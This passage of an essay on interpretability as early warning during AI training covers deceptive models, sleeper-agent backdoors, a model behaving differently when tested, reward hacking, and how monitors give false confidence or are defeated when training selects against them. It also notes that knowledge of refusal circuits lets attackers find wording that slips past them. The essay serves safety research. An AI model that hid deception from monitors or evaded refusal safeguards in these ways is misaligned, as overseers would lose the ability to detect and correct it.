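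The tests worked in this case, since the company did not release the model. An earlier warning might have saved much of the cost of training it. OpenAI has not said when in training the model's honesty declined or whether it declined suddenly, so it is unclear whether an earlier warning was possible.

### Too late, and never complete

Amodei himself described a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years (by 2030 to 2035), but he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Since then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up on fully understanding models and turned to work that should be useful sooner.

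Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing in AI Frontiers in May 2025, doubt that more time would help. A model's weights fill terabytes, and people can only work with an explanation of about a paragraph. They argue that if so short an explanation were accurate, developers could have built a far smaller model. A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They point to a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but these worked less well when the question format changed slightly.

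This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model, but a forecast needs much less. Howe's rule follows one kind of attention head and ignores almost everything else in the network. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing molecules. The two authors favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and persona vectors are patterns of that kind. *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in its actual environment, but it allows that coarse models can make reliable predictions of limited scope.

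The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer. Howe's simpler rule failed once something else could also cause the networks to form the same head, and many more things could cause this in a frontier model.

### Deception and the missing proof

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable protection against deceptive AI, but he changed his mind, as he explains in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he expects neither interpretability nor testing to achieve that for systems far more intelligent than people. Advocates of interpretability usually argue that an advanced model can fake its behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda replies that they hold testing to a stricter standard than interpretability. Current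 interpretability tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

His main difficulty is proving a negative. If researchers find no circuit for deception, they may have missed one, and he asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, 99%, or 99.99% to rule one out. A reader of the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Another reader answered that existing explanations account for more like 20 to 50% of the small parts they address.

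Early warning avoids some of this because researchers look for a change by comparing a model with its earlier checkpoints, which is easier than proving that something is absent. One of Nanda's readers argued similarly that knowing whether a model's level of deception was rising or falling would be enough. But a model that is getting better at deceiving might also be getting better at hiding it, so a falling measurement could be a bad sign.

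Amodei thought that catching a model in deceitful thoughts would settle the argument about whether the danger is real. A reader who works on controlling untrustworthy models doubted that anything except bad behaviour would convince people. A developer who halts an expensive run because of an internal signal, before the model has misbehaved, will face the same doubt from colleagues.

Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one of several imperfect protections. Its errors are likely to differ from those of ordinary tests, so a model that gets past one may not get past the other. In 2025 he thought reading a model's written reasoning was a better first choice, but that advice looks weaker now that the newest models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

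### Whether ordinary tests are enough

A developer who wants a forecast rather than an explanation might do better without looking inside the model. Snell and colleagues predicted new abilities from fine-tuning experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints during fine-tuning and could usually stop before the model became misaligned. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra through testing. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* mocks the field's best-known discovery, induction heads, by remarking that researchers may be on track to reverse-engineer a text-search function.

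Automated auditors are AI agents that investigate another model by choosing and running experiments. Barez and colleagues report that giving these agents tools for reading the other model's internal activity has not clearly improved their results either.

Tests fail when a model behaves differently because it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. They also fail when bad behaviour has a trigger that the testers don't know. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models with harmful behaviour that standard tests did not reveal. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that they could detect this behaviour from the models' internal activity. But researchers had deliberately trained these models to behave harmfully, so the result doesn't show that deception arising by itself would be as easy to detect.

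Ordinary tests, and forecasts based on them, are a better investment than internal signals for an ability like writing code, which a model has no obvious reason to hide. The case for internal signals is strongest where a developer can't trust the test scores.

### False confidence

A monitor that stays quiet is reassuring, and it may reassure people too much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous ability will appear in the next month of training. A developer believes that the monitor would detect it 80% of the time, and gives a false alarm in 5% of the months when nothing is coming. If the alarm doesn't go off, the developer should lower the estimate from 10% to

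(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.3%

Now suppose the ability can develop through either of two equally likely circuits, and the monitor covers only one. It then detects the ability 40% of the time, and the correct estimate is 6.6%. The developer has underestimated the risk by a factor of nearly three and could not tell this from the monitor's output.

The problem is realistic, since networks have learned to add with the clock method, the pizza method and perhaps others. Even careful explanations can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts to explain how small networks combine elements of a mathematical group. The second team argued that the first team's account was incomplete and proposed another. The third team found both incomplete and offered a broader account that included them.

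They recommend stating exactly what an investigation covered. "No deception circuit exists" is a much stronger claim than "we found none among the most influential tenth of the connections." They also advise against treating such an analysis as sufficient evidence on its own. A developer who follows this advice would do all the usual testing whatever the analysis found, and more if it found a warning sign.

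### Faster capabilities

Knowing how abilities form can help developers produce them. Baherwani and colleagues greatly sped up learning by nudging attention towards the right positions. Developers can also use Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form to get them sooner. And if a developer wants an ability, a forecast that it will arrive next week is a reason to keep paying for the training run.

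Companies also have commercial motives for this research. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions, and he encouraged competitors to invest in it too.

So far the speed-ups seem small compared with what developers gain from more computation and better data. Baherwani and colleagues knew the right positions only because they had designed the task. This reply would no longer be convincing if researchers found precursors for broad abilities such as planning, which are the ones most needed for early warning.

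Attackers can use the same knowledge. Someone who has access to a model and knows which circuit makes it refuse dangerous requests can look for wording that doesn't activate that circuit. Barez and colleagues want researchers to weigh this risk before they publish details and to give developers time to fix weaknesses first. They don't think the risk justifies restricting the field, because open research also lets others find mistakes in the safeguards.

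### Signals that training spoils

A signal may stop working once developers train against it. If they penalise a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception, the model can reduce the penalty by becoming honest or by representing deception in a way the detector misses. The model that Chen and colleagues penalised for syntactic attention still learned a good deal of grammar in another way, so someone who measured only syntactic attention would have underestimated how much grammar it had learned. Barez and colleagues fear an arms race in which better tools push models towards forms that are harder to inspect.

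Keeping the signal out of the training objective helps but isn't a complete solution, because retraining after each alarm also selects for models that the monitor misses. Suppose a company changes the settings and tries again whenever the alarm goes off. Each attempt has a 20% chance of not producing the dangerous ability, a 72% chance of producing it and setting off the alarm, and an 8% chance of producing it unnoticed. The monitor therefore detects the ability in 90% of the cases where it develops. If the company makes one attempt and gives up when the alarm goes off, it has an 8% chance of ending up with a dangerous model that it believes is safe. If it keeps trying until the alarm stays silent, that chance rises to 8/28, or about 29%.

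The final step of the loop is therefore useful only if it includes tests that were not used to decide which run to keep. A developer would need to reserve some measurements for this step and use them rarely.

### Agents, rewards and tools

Most of the evidence on circuits and jumps comes from pre-training, but the events that alarmed OpenAI in 2026 involved agents, which use tools over many steps and learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning. Researchers have studied jumps in agents far less. In their study of reward hacking, Abahana and colleagues sorted changes between checkpoints into four kinds, including collapse, in which the reward and the quality people see both fall. They based their predictions on signs such as how varied the model's outputs are, none of which required finding a circuit.

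OpenAI's detectors show that a company can read internal activity throughout reinforcement learning with considerable but manageable overhead. Finding circuits in the same models may be harder. Many current models send each token through only a few of their MLPs, called experts. If a researcher patches one layer, later layers may route tokens to different experts, so it is hard to tell which effects come from the patch itself.

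An agent can also improve suddenly when nothing in the network has changed. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of its attempts. Then someone gives it a tool that detects a failed step and lets it try that step once more. Each step now succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole break-in succeeds 95% of the time. No new circuit has formed, so a monitor that compares checkpoints would find nothing. But anyone who had measured the success rate of the individual steps and knew the tool was coming could have calculated the jump in advance.
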